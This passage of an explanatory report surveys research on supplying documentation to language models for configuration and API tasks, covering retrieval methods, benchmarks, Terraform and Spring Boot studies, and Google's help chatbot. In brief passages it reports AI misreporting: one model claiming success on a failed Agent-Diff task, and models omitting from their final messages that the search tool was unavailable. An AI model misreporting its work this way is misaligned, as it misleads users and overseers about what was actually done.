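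Many systems search by both words and meaning, then merge the two rankings. One method, which *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) tested on documents that mix text and tables, scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. A passage that ranks 1st by words and 4th by meaning scores 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.032. It ranks above a passage that is 30th by words and 2nd by meaning, which scores about 0.027.

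A reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each passage, can then reorder the top passages. It may detect when a passage mentions the directive only in passing. But Maninger and colleagues left theirs out because it didn't improve on their embedding search, which ranked the right endpoint first for 75.7% of tasks and in the top five for 95.2%.

Finally, the software adds the best passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer token by token as usual. Its weights haven't changed, but its input now contains the setting's correct name and the statement that the timeout applies between two successive reads. This makes the right answer much more likely, although the model can still give an answer that contradicts the passage.

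### Why option names need exact matching

BM25, a standard formula for ranking passages by their words, gives rare words more weight. If n of a manual's N passages contain a word, the weight of that word is:

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

Suppose a manual has 1,000 passages, of which 900 contain "nginx", 80 contain "timeout" and 4 contain `proxy_read_timeout`. The weights are then about 0.1, 2.5 and 5.4, so the full name counts for twice as much as "timeout" and about 50 times as much as "nginx". The full name gets this weight only if the search software indexes it as one word. If the software splits names at the underscores, the entry for `proxy_send_timeout` matches two of the three parts.

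Searching by meaning can blur these distinctions. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) describes this problem in engineering documents, where a user may want information about one pier of one bridge, but the pages about other bridges read almost the same and so get similar numbers. nginx's entries for `proxy_read_timeout`, `fastcgi_read_timeout` and `uwsgi_read_timeout` also read almost the same.

Exact matching has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the user knowing the right words. The question "How long will nginx hang on for a slow app?" shares hardly any words with the manual, which calls the app a "proxied server", but an embedding index can still find the entry.

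Tests of the two methods give mixed results. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared them on four Indian regulatory documents. Three of the five embedding models beat BM25 in 72% to 86% of the set-ups, while another lost to it in 72%. BM25 did better on two of the documents and embeddings on the other two. *MatClaw* (2026), which describes an agent that writes materials-science code, reports the best accuracy with BM25 and passages divided according to the code's structure. A manual full of exact names is probably more like code than regulations, so searching it should include word matching.

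### Rare and common calls to cloud services

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how much documentation helps models get exact names right. Its benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks that each require one call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Each task gives a few lines of code and a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group", then stops just before the call. A call has a name and named arguments, so it is fairly similar to a configuration option.

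The researchers tested each answer by making an empty function with the real call's arguments and checking whether Python would accept the model's call to it. An answer fails if it uses an invented name, includes an unsupported argument, omits a required one, or calls a real function that does a different job. The test doesn't check argument values, so the equivalent of the right nginx directive with a useless number would pass.

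Jain and colleagues also counted how often each call appears in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code. They classed a call as rare if it appeared at most 10 times and as common if it appeared more than 100 times. These are the shares of valid answers without documentation:

| Model | Common calls | In between | Rare calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
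| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems on HumanEval, a general programming test, so its trouble with rare calls wasn't a general weakness at coding. In just over half of its failures on rare calls, it used a call that doesn't exist, so it invented a name in about a third of the rare tasks. All these models are now very old, so their scores are mainly useful as history, but the experiments with documentation still show when it helps.

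### What the page has to contain

The researchers ran their detailed experiments on StarCoder2-3B, a small open-weight model. In one, they guaranteed that the model received the right page and varied how much of it they included:

| What the model received | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 42% |
| the name | 36 | 53% |
| the name and a prose description | 79 | 53% |
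| the name and a list of arguments | 53 | 87% |
| the name, description and arguments | 95 | 87% |
| the full page | 685 | 89% |

The formal specification of the call, a list of arguments marked as required or optional, raised the share of valid calls far more than the description did, and in fewer words. This suggests that when pasting documentation into a chatbot, it helps to include the lines that give an option's syntax, permitted values and context, because a summary of its purpose may leave out information the model lacks.

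Code examples in the documentation can also improve accuracy. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) cites a study of 1,017 functions from less common Python libraries, where removing the examples cut accuracy from 66–82% to 22–39%. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that retrieving usage examples for private code libraries also improved the models' results on every measure. CloudAPIBench may understate the value of examples because it checks only the form of a single call.

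Models can still make many errors when given the right documentation. *Learning from Execution* (2026) gave models every page they needed to use private libraries, but each model still passed fewer than 60% of the tasks. One answer used `ndx.average`, a function that wasn't in the supplied documentation.

When Ashik and colleagues tested models on changed Python functions, documentation worked least well where developers had changed an existing function's name, parameters or return type. Only 58% of those examples ran, compared with 77% where the model had to switch to a replacement function. A change to one parameter is easy to overlook when the rest of the page matches what the model already learned. When the models also reasoned first and then checked their code against the documentation for unsupported or invented arguments, the overall success rate rose from 66% to about 74%, mostly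 because of the check.

Documentation can also lead a model to add unnecessary settings. Maninger and colleagues tested 24 open-weight models, most of them now old, on calls to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Documentation more than doubled the average share of correct calls, which was only 13% without it. But when the researchers had already filled in the right endpoint, documentation reduced correctness by 3%, because the models added parameters that the task didn't need. A user who supplies a page listing 20 nginx directives may similarly get a configuration that sets several of them unnecessarily.

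Maninger and colleagues also used the specification to restrict what the models could write. During generation, their software set the probability of any token that would break the specification to zero. This prevented the models from producing an illegal address or argument, and average correctness roughly tripled when the models had to write the whole call. For nginx, the same method would prevent a model from writing `proxy_total_timeout`, but the model could still use `proxy_read_timeout` for the wrong job. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which the researchers didn't have for GPT-4o.

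### When the search finds the wrong page

Real retrieval sometimes fails, so Jain and colleagues built a retriever whose precision they could adjust. When it supplied a single page, which was the right one half the time, StarCoder2-3B's share of valid answers rose from 12% to 46% on rare calls but fell from 84% to 67% on common ones. Supplying two or more pages recovered part of that loss.

These results imply a simple rule. Let p be the retriever's precision, R the model's accuracy with the right page, W its accuracy with a wrong page, and C its closed-book accuracy. Retrieval is worth using when:

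p × R + (1 − p) × W > C

Solving for p gives the precision at which retrieval starts to pay:

p > (C − W)/(R − W)

On common calls, StarCoder2-3B needed a precision above 80% to match its closed-book score of 84%. If the break-even point was exactly 80%, the score of 67% at 50% precision implies that accuracy was about 96% with the right page (R) and 39% with a wrong one (W). A wrong page would then have cut the model's accuracy to less than half its closed-book score.

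For rare calls, C is so low that almost any search is worthwhile. Because W can't be negative, StarCoder2-3B's break-even point for these calls is at most 13%.

GPT-4o lost much more on common calls, falling from 94% to 55% with the same retriever. Even if it was always right with the right page, it must have been right only about 9% of the time with a wrong one. To break even on common calls, the retriever would therefore have had to find the right page at least 93% of the time, compared with at most 40% for rare ones. The instructions probably made the loss worse, because they told GPT-4o to write a single call and nothing else, so it could not flag an irrelevant page.

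Instructions can also make a model more likely to abstain. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports 147 runs in which a model was told to answer only from the supplied text and was given true but off-topic passages. The model abstained every time, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different instruction. The rule above counts those abstentions as failures, but for a server setting, abstaining may be better than guessing.

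### Retrieving only when the model needs it

The best policy under the break-even rule is to fetch documentation only for the settings a model doesn't know. Jain and colleagues tried two ways of identifying those settings. In both, the model first writes an answer without documentation. If the software then decides to search, it uses that answer as the query, so even an invented name can lead to real names that share its words.

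One trigger is an index lookup, which starts a documentation search only if the name in the model's answer isn't on the list of real names. The invented name `proxy_total_timeout` would trigger a search, but the real setting `proxy_read_timeout` would not. With this trigger and the retriever that was right half the time, StarCoder2-3B scored 85% on common calls, slightly better than without documentation. On rare calls it scored 36%, compared with 46% when it always searched. The lookup misses any answer that misuses a real name, as nearly half of GPT-4o's failures on rare calls did.

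The other trigger is the model's confidence, measured as the lowest probability among the tokens that make up the name. Suppose a model gives the tokens of `proxy_total_timeout` probabilities of 99%, 40% and 98%. Its confidence is 40%, because one doubtful token makes the whole name doubtful. For StarCoder2-3B, searching whenever confidence was below roughly 70% to 80% gave the best results.

Jain and colleagues then combined the triggers, searching if the name didn't exist or the confidence was below 80%. GPT-4o improved the most over always searching:

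| When GPT-4o received documentation | Common calls | Rare calls | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 94% | 39% | 66% |
| always | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| when triggered | 94% | 55% | 75% |

The triggers started a search for 3% of the common calls and 51% of the rare ones. They beat searching every time, even on rare calls, because they skipped the search for many answers that GPT-4o already had right. The averages depend on the benchmark's mix of common and rare calls, and about 43% of its tasks use rare ones. Everyday questions probably involve a larger share of common calls, which would make searching every time with a poor retriever look even worse.

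Later work weakened the case for confidence triggers. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared them with simple policies that read the same average number of passages, such as searching for a random half of the questions. At an average of half a passage per question, the trigger outperformed these policies in all seven settings, by 1 to 7.5 percentage points. When more passages were allowed, it kept a substantial advantage only in some of the tests where retrieval often turned the model's correct answers into wrong ones. Having the model answer without passages first took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so a trigger saves time only if it skips most searches.

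A newer method tests in advance where each model needs documentation. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, tested models on the functions of a program that simulates electricity grids. For each request, their software predicted which functions the answer would need and supplied documentation mainly for those on which the model had scored poorly. This was nearly as accurate as supplying all the documentation and used 41% of the text. A company could do the same for its own product's settings, but it would have to test each new model.

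### What has changed with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated CloudAPIBench on the current leading models. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is the closest newer test. It tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 224 tasks in copies of four office services. Supplying the relevant documentation raised the share of tasks the models completed by 7 percentage points on average.

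Most of the clear benefit was on Box, a file-sharing service that added a feature called Hubs in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Documentation raised the average score by 19 points on tasks that used Hubs and by about 3 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 32 points on the Hubs tasks and nothing on the rest. In one task without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried a different Box feature, Collections, and reported success although it had failed. With the documentation, it used the right feature and finished the task.

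The models in this test could send trial requests to the services and read the errors, even without documentation. A closed-book chatbot can't do that, so it might gain more from the same documentation. Adding the documentation of the three other services hurt performance much less than adding the wrong pages did in CloudAPIBench. The average score fell by 4 points on Linear, a project-management service, but didn't fall on the other services. The prompt always included the right page too, which probably explains much of the difference.

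Other results also suggest that documentation helps less when a model already knows more. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) asked models 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Searching the literature raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to 48.5, while GPT-5.4 did not improve significantly.

The more questions a model can answer correctly on its own, the more correct answers retrieved passages can spoil. Dong and colleagues gave two sizes of Qwen3 five passages each from a large Wikipedia index for trivia questions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the passages corrected 9% of its answers and spoiled 16%, so its accuracy fell from 68% to 62%. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 54% and gained about one point. When the smaller model instead received passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer, its accuracy rose to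 84%. The small-pool result is more relevant to a chatbot that searches one product's manual, and the Wikipedia results are more relevant to one that searches the open web.

Telling a model to ignore unhelpful text may not be enough. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered 19.5% of questions correctly without retrieval and 12% with it. Telling the model it could rely on its own knowledge raised the second figure only to 12.5%. Larger reasoning models seem to handle incorrect retrieved material more reliably than other models do, as Do, Taleka and colleagues found in *IRB* (2026). They also concluded that improving the retriever would probably increase accuracy more cheaply than switching to a larger model.

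### Google's help pages

In October 2026 Google began putting Ask Google Help, a chatbot that uses its Gemini models, in front of its support articles. *Even Google's own support pages aren't safe from the Gemini takeover* (Keverenge, 2026) reported finding it on the help sites for Google Play, Chrome, Google Home and Nest, and Gemini Apps. The chatbot draws on Google's documentation and links to relevant articles. Days later, *Google support pages start defaulting to AI chatbots* (Schoon, 2026) reported that Google Account help pages were opening with an AI summary instead of the full article. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Support Pages Start Defaulting to AI Chatbots* (2026), even direct links to an article now lead to the summary, and readers must press "View Sources" to reach the original. Pixel phone help still opened with articles.

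Neither Google nor the press seems to have published accuracy figures for it. Google warns that the answers can be inaccurate and collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a user may rate an answer before trying it. Keverenge reports one faulty answer, which displayed the raw addresses of images, a formatting error rather than a wrong instruction.

Someone who follows a link to a particular help page has already found the right document, so the retriever's precision hardly matters for the first summary. The main risk in that summary is that it omits a condition, such as which device or account type a step applies to. Follow-up questions can require a new search, which may retrieve the wrong page. One article that now opens with a summary covers securing a hacked Google account, where a missing step could do far more harm than a wrong menu path usually does.

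## What if the right setting depends on other settings or on the local system?

Even a complete and accurate manual page usually describes only one setting in one program. But whether a value works can depend on a setting in another program, or on a fact about the user's system that no manual contains. This problem is common with port numbers, which direct network traffic to the right program on a machine.

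Suppose a company has an application written with Spring Boot, a framework for Java programs. It runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own set of ports, and a tool called Docker Compose manages the container. nginx runs outside the container and passes visitors' requests to the application. Three files now have to agree:

| File | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spring Boot's `application.yml` | `server.port: 8080` | makes the application listen on port 8080 inside the container |
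| Docker Compose's `compose.yaml` | `"9000:8080"` | connects port 9000 on the machine to port 8080 in the container |
| nginx's `nginx.conf` | `proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:9000;` | sends requests to port 9000 on the machine |

The two 8080s must match and so must the two 9000s, but the pairs don't have to match each other. If a developer changes only Spring Boot's port to 8081, every line is still valid and `nginx -t` still succeeds, but visitors get an error page. The three manuals explain what each line does, but they can't show which numbers this company uses or whether another program on the machine has already taken port 9000.

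In *On Automating Configuration Dependency Validation via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Simon, Mailach and colleagues call such a link a configuration dependency. They point out that manuals almost never describe dependencies between options, so developers work them out from forum posts, other people's projects and web searches. A chatbot with retrieval can search the same places, but the results depend heavily on which fact is missing.

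### Valid and intended configurations

Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from configuration files, involves many dependencies. Users describe each piece of infrastructure as a resource and set its options, called arguments. For example, the resource for a subnet (a section of a private network) needs a `vpc_id` argument that identifies its network.

In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 458 requests for Terraform files. Terraform first tested whether each file was technically valid, using a program that imitates Amazon's cloud. A policy checker then compared the valid files with a formal statement of what the request was meant to produce. Without documentation to consult, GPT-4o produced 170 valid files (37%), of which 124 (27% of the total) also matched the request.

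The invalid files contained 774 errors, nearly all of them violations of the schema:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| uses an argument that is not allowed there | 326 |
| leaves out a required argument | 140 |
| adds an unsupported block (a group of arguments) | 104 |
| leaves out a required block | 64 |
| uses a type of resource that does not exist | 44 |
| all others | 96 |

The researchers classified every error by where it appeared (in the syntax, in the schema, while running, or in the match with the request) and by how the model went wrong. Of the technical errors, 65% were false facts, 26.5% were omissions, 7% were failures to fit the context, such as two conflicting arguments, and only 1.5% were broken structure. GPT-4o handled Terraform's grammar well but not its lists of permitted names.

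Nekrasov and colleagues searched the change records of Terraform's Amazon plug-in to find out whether the unsupported arguments were outdated. Only 17 of the 326 had been valid in the past, so they classed the other 309 as hallucinations. That count is probably too high, because it would include real arguments put in the wrong place. One of their examples is an error about `set_identifier` in an `aws_route53_record` resource, which does have an argument of that name. The model had probably put it inside the wrong block.

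Some of the invented names may come from public example code. Terraform users often write modules, reusable packages of configuration with option names of their own choosing:

```hcl
module "photos" {
  source           = "./company-bucket"
  encryption_level = "high"
}
```

Here `encryption_level` works because the company's module defines it. A model trained on many such files might write `encryption_level` directly into Amazon's storage resource, where Terraform would reject it. This is another plausible cause of invented settings, besides the naming patterns that seem to produce false nginx directives, but Nekrasov and colleagues couldn't check it against GPT-4o's training data.

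They then supplied official documentation in several ways. Plain retrieval added the five passages closest to the request. Another version used a knowledge graph, a network of facts that linked 199 types of resource to their arguments, blocks and examples. The graph also recorded which arguments and blocks were required. The software searched for passages as before, then looked up the resources they described in the graph. The model therefore received a resource's required arguments even if the search had found a different part of its page.

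| Documentation supplied | Valid | Share of valid files that match the request | Valid and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| plain retrieval | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| knowledge graph | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| graph with relevant optional arguments | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| the same, with descriptions written by a model | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| the same, with linked resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

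The prompts were about 1,430 tokens long for plain retrieval and 1,460 for the basic graph, so the graph's advantage came from better selection, not more text. False facts fell from 502 with no documentation to 136 with plain retrieval and 61 with the graph.

The last version in the table addresses dependencies most directly. Along with each resource the search found, it supplied any resources that resource refers to, such as the network for a subnet. It solved 12 tasks that the other methods failed, but the extra material led the model to overcomplicate simple requests. Overall, it didn't score significantly differently from the version without linked resources.

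Some of the paper's figures disagree. The abstract gives 75.3% as the best rate of technical validity, but in the detailed results that number is the share of valid files that matched the request. Technical validity was 83.2% for the same version and 84.2% at best. The error analysis covers 458 tasks, while the retrieval tests cover 457. One summary gives the final success rate as 60.4%, which belongs to the version with linked resources. These discrepancies don't change the overall result.

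### Why agreement with the request levelled off

Documentation more than doubled the number of valid files, but about a quarter of them still didn't match the request. Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that models can become good at writing Terraform while remaining poor at designing infrastructure. Their examples suggest that the requests and the checks also contributed to the failures.

One request was "Create a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes in us-east-1." MSK is an Amazon service for passing messages between programs, and brokers are the servers that pass them. GPT-4o created an ordinary cluster, but the check required a serverless one. Users can't choose the number of brokers in a serverless cluster, so no answer could have satisfied the whole request.

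The model failed another task because it left out `tier = "WebServer"` from a web-hosting resource. Terraform sets that argument to `WebServer` by default, so the missing line would probably have made no difference. The researchers had already corrected 117 of the benchmark's 458 intent checks, some of which accepted only one way of meeting a request. Other failures were real, such as files missing a necessary resource.

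Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested newer and older models on 186 updated tasks from the same benchmark. Jouini counted the failures at each stage, which makes it possible to calculate how many valid files matched the request:

| Model and help | Valid | Share of valid files that match the request | Valid and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
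| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 81% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 77% | 81% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o with documentation tools | 75% | 94% | 70.4% |
| the same, with up to three repairs | 92% | 92% | 84.4% |
| the same, and shown the intent check | 95% | 98% | 93.0% |

GPT-5.4 recalled the schema much more accurately than GPT-4o, but its valid files were no more likely to match the request. This supports the idea that getting the permitted names right and matching the user's intent are separate problems. But documentation raised GPT-4o's matching rate from 81% to 94% in Jouini's tests, while the rate had hardly moved in Nekrasov and colleagues' tests. Jouini let the model look things up repeatedly as it worked, and also corrected faulty tasks. Either change could explain the difference, so the earlier levelling off isn't a general limit on what documentation can do.

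After the repairs, 14 valid files still failed the intent check. When Jouini included the text of the check in the prompt, that number fell to 3. The 93% isn't a realistic score for everyday use, because the model had seen how its files would be checked. But the result does show that the model could write most of those files correctly once it had the requirements missing from the original requests.

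### Finding settings that have to match

Simon and colleagues tested whether models can recognise dependencies like the one between the two 8080s. They used an existing tool to find pairs of settings with equal values in ten popular Spring Boot projects and took 50 pairs from each project. They checked all 500 by hand and found 199 real dependencies. In the other 301, the values were equal by coincidence or because developers had kept them the same for tidiness.

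They scored the models by precision and recall. Suppose a project has 10 real dependencies, and a model flags 8 pairs of settings, of which 6 are real dependencies. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real dependencies that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. Developers waste time on unrelated settings when precision is low, and when recall is low they change one setting without learning that another has to change too.

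The researchers tried eight retrieval variants on 350 of the pairs. All of them drew on official documentation, Stack Overflow, GitHub and web search, but they differed in their search models and in whether they supplied three or five passages. These are the results for the best variant:

| Model | Precision alone | Precision with retrieval | Recall alone | Recall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
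| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

About 140 of the 350 pairs were real dependencies. At the average scores, a model alone would find about 64 of them and raise about 21 false alarms. With retrieval, it would find about 76 and raise about 37 false alarms.

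Even that mixed result depends on one model. GPT-4o-mini's recall more than quadrupled with retrieval, and without that model, average recall would have slipped from 0.52 to 0.50 when retrieval was added. Of the six models, all now old, three improved overall and three got worse. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026), a related test with some newer models, also found a trade-off between precision and recall. When extracting dependencies for IT security audits, Claude 4.5 Haiku found 70% of them with a precision of 44%, while GPT-4o mini found 36% with a precision of 69%.

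Retrieval probably helped so little because the passages rarely contained the answer. Web pages made up two thirds of the top search results, and official documentation made up 9% to 14% of the results at each rank. A page can explain `server.port` correctly without showing whether two modules of a particular project must use the same value.

### Context designed from the failures

Simon and colleagues then examined all 1,192 wrong answers the models gave with and without retrieval. Port numbers, which appear in many tutorials, accounted for only about 4% of the errors. GPT-4o made no port errors without retrieval and one with it.

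About 40% of the errors involved inheritance in Maven, a tool for building Java programs. A part of a Maven project takes its settings from a parent file unless it overrides them, so a model has to know how the project's files relate to each other. In another 31%, models treated settings as dependent on each other when developers had only kept their values the same for tidiness. In about 8%, the relevant information was missing, wasn't retrieved or wasn't used, and about 4% concerned whether parts of a project share a resource such as a database. Another 9% followed no common pattern.

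The researchers used this analysis to redesign the context. They wrote a description of each project's structure and resources by hand, made the definition of a dependency more precise, and supplied two similar examples with answers. On the 150 held-out pairs, precision averaged 0.84 and recall 0.70, compared with 0.62 and 0.30 for models given the new definition but no other context.

The paper reports these improvements as 35% in precision and 133% in recall. But GPT-4o-mini flagged nothing without the extra context, and the researchers counted its precision and recall as zero. Excluding that model from the averages reduces the gains to about 15% in precision and 92% in recall. GPT-4o's recall, for example, rose from 0.34 to 0.80 while its precision stayed above 0.9.

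The test pairs came from the same ten projects the researchers had studied, and someone had to write the project descriptions. A chatbot wouldn't have that information about a new user's project unless the user supplied it or the chatbot could read the files. The experiment also added the descriptions and the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Manuals and past support tickets

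An organisation's old support tickets can contain local knowledge that its manuals lack. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) tested both sources at a Purdue University centre that runs supercomputers for researchers. Its users ask why a job failed or why software won't load, which is fairly close to troubleshooting settings.

The researchers extracted 11,244 questions and answers from old tickets and used them to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, or train the existing model further on new examples. They also built one retrieval system that searched the centre's 849 pages of documentation and another that searched the tickets. A merged system combined the answers from the fine-tuned model and the documentation search. The researchers instructed it to prefer the documentation if those answers disagreed about a command, path or web address.

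Many of the ticket answers described something a staff member had done, such as raising a user's storage quota, and a model trained on them would produce false claims of having done the same. Another model rewrote these answers as instructions for requesting the change. Barezi and colleagues then removed 632 more answers that still claimed an action or reported a temporary state, such as an outage.

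Each system answered 400 questions from tickets that had not been used for training. Two other AI models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, compared the answers with the staff's resolutions and scored them from 1 to 5:

| System | Correctness, average | Correctness, Qwen | Correctness, Gemma | Completeness | Helpfulness | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original Llama 3, no documents | 2.87 | 3.34 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 3.66 | 255 |
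| documentation retrieval | 2.78 | 3.18 | 2.38 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 154 |
| ticket retrieval | 2.86 | 3.15 | 2.58 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 184 |
| fine-tuned on tickets | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 3.57 | 76 |
| merged system | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.32 | 2.63 | 3.20 | 112 |

The fine-tuned model has the best average for correctness, but only because of Gemma's scores. Qwen rated the original Llama 3 slightly higher. The fine-tuned model's wording was also much closer to the staff's, which is unsurprising because it had trained on answers in the same style. Longer answers tended to score higher for completeness, even though the judges were instructed not to reward length.

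Both judges rated the merged system the least correct. The fine-tuned model's answer was clearly better on 144 questions and the documentation search's on 44, but the merged answer was usually closer to the documentation search's, partly because of the rule favoring it. On 30% of the questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the worse of its two source answers.

Returning one of the two answers unchanged worked better. A simple program that chose between them averaged 3.19 for correctness, no better than always using the fine-tuned model. Using the judges' scores to pick the better answer every time would have raised the average to 3.41, but neither of the two methods the researchers tried could reliably identify the better answer.

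These results are weak evidence about the best current chatbots. Purdue did not allow ticket text to leave the university, so the researchers used small Llama models to answer the questions. A stronger model might merge two answers without losing the useful parts. Human experts have also not yet confirmed the judges' scores, though the centre's support staff are rating a sample.

### Why documentation helped in one study and not the others

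The three studies' results on retrieval seem to conflict because the models lacked different kinds of facts. GPT-4o mostly lacked Terraform's lists of permitted arguments, which are in the official documentation. In the Spring Boot projects, the models had to know whether two equal values needed to stay equal, which usually depended on how someone had organised the project. Many of Purdue's tickets were requests for changes to accounts or storage that only staff could make, and the user guides often didn't cover them.

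All three studies found that more material on the right subject can make answers worse. Linked resources complicated simple Terraform requests, retrieved web pages led most models to raise more false alarms, and Purdue's merged answers were worse than the ones they came from. If a passage covers the right program but lacks the fact the model needs, the model still has to guess, and the passage can make a wrong guess look better supported.

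The strength of the model matters too. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o improved on both Terraform and the Spring Boot dependencies, while the smaller DeepSeek model and both Llama models got worse on the dependencies. This may partly explain why documentation helped Purdue's small models so little. The scoring also differed, because a correct answer from Purdue's manual could get a low score if the staff had solved the problem another way, whereas Terraform accepted any valid file.

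### What the project's files leave open

Some local facts are in files that the user could show to the chatbot. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) removed the files that Docker used to run three applications, each made up of several services. They then gave GPT Codex 5.3 the applications' code and had it write replacements.

The model got the application ports right in all three applications. One needed a newer version of Rust before it would build, and then all three worked. For one of them, the database password had been in a deleted file, so the model made up a new password and used it for both the database and the program that connects to it. This was harmless because the two copies only had to match. This is a good reason to ask a chatbot for all the connected files at once instead of one at a time.

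The model did worse on choices that can't be read from the code. In both applications whose developers had kept an internal service private, it opened that service's port to the host machine. In all three applications, it also put every service on one shared network, without the separation the developers had used. The code shows which port a service listens on, but usually not who should be allowed to reach it. Three applications are too few to estimate an error rate, but the same distinction applies to the company with nginx. A chatbot can find port 8080 in Spring Boot's file, but not whether visitors should be able to bypass nginx.

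Stating such choices in the request can greatly change the result. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models for Terraform files with and without security requirements. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, passed the Trivy security scanner about 3% of the time when the request didn't mention security, and 92.5% of the time when the request listed the required protections in detail.

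More detailed guidelines didn't always help. GPT-5.4's files passed the Trivy scanner more often with general security guidelines than with the detailed list, because the list led the model to add encrypted logs whose dependencies Trivy couldn't resolve. Checkov, a stricter scanner, rejected most files from every model, including 77% of Claude's even with the detailed list.

Vargas and colleagues also found that many valid files failed when Terraform tried to plan the changes. GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files, but 27% of them failed at this step. Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 planning failures happened because the file declared a variable, such as a name or an address, without giving it a value. The benchmark counts this as a failure because nobody was there to supply the value. When the model can't know a user's network address, a clearly marked blank is better for that user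 than an invented value that Terraform accepts.

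## Does web search fix the problem?

Most people who ask about a setting don't supply the manual. They use a chatbot that can search the web for documentation. Search usually makes answers more accurate, but it isn't reliable. In the most relevant test, it halved the share of coding answers containing something invented for one leading model but didn't reduce it for another.

### From question to web page

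A chatbot with web search decides whether to search, writes one or more queries, chooses pages from the results, reads them and writes an answer, often with links. Any of these steps can go wrong on a question about settings.

Suppose a user with nginx 1.28 asks how to turn on HTTP/2. The current line is `http2 on;`, but an old forum post recommends `listen 443 ssl http2;`, which was correct at the time. The model may not search at all, because the old line appeared so often in its training data that the answer seems certain. If it does search, it may use a query without the version, such as "nginx enable http2", and the forum post may then rank above the manual. If the results show only titles and short extracts, the model can choose the post without seeing its date.

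Reading the post may not help either. A later reply might explain that the syntax has changed, but the model will miss it if the software passes on only the start of the page. Even if the model opens the manual, it can still write the old syntax it learned in training.

The old line would still work for this user, while someone with nginx 1.24 could have more trouble following the current manual, because that version rejects `http2 on;`. So besides preferring new or official pages, a model has to compare the version on the page with the version on the user's machine, and ask which version the user has if they haven't said.

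A false assumption in the question causes a different problem. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes February 2026 tests of six search-enabled models on questions based on BBC News reports. It notes that models have difficulty answering correctly when a question contains a mistaken name, and are more likely to answer wrongly when a page lacks the necessary facts. Both could happen when a user asks how to set `proxy_total_timeout`, which doesn't exist in nginx. The search would probably return pages about nginx's real timeouts that don't mention this, so the model would have to notice that the exact name is missing from all of them.

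The search tool can also fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models were given tasks that normally require search, but the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI measured how often a model's final message omitted this fact. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The test left out the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its own products to discourage such omissions, so they should be less common in ChatGPT. Still, a chatbot may not have looked anything up if its answer doesn't link to a page.

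### What HalluHard measured

HalluHard, the multi-turn conversation benchmark mentioned earlier, came out in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is prompted to cite its sources next to the claims they support.

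The coding part is closest to software settings, with 200 conversations about Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One conversation opens with a request for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, which servers in a group use to keep each other up to date. GPT-5-mini, with web search, checked each answer for made-up installation steps, imports and function calls. If it found even one, the whole answer counted as a hallucination.

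For each of the other three subjects, the researchers used 100 opening questions and sampled up to five claims from every answer. Their software searched for evidence on each claim, opened the most promising pages and PDFs, and checked whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

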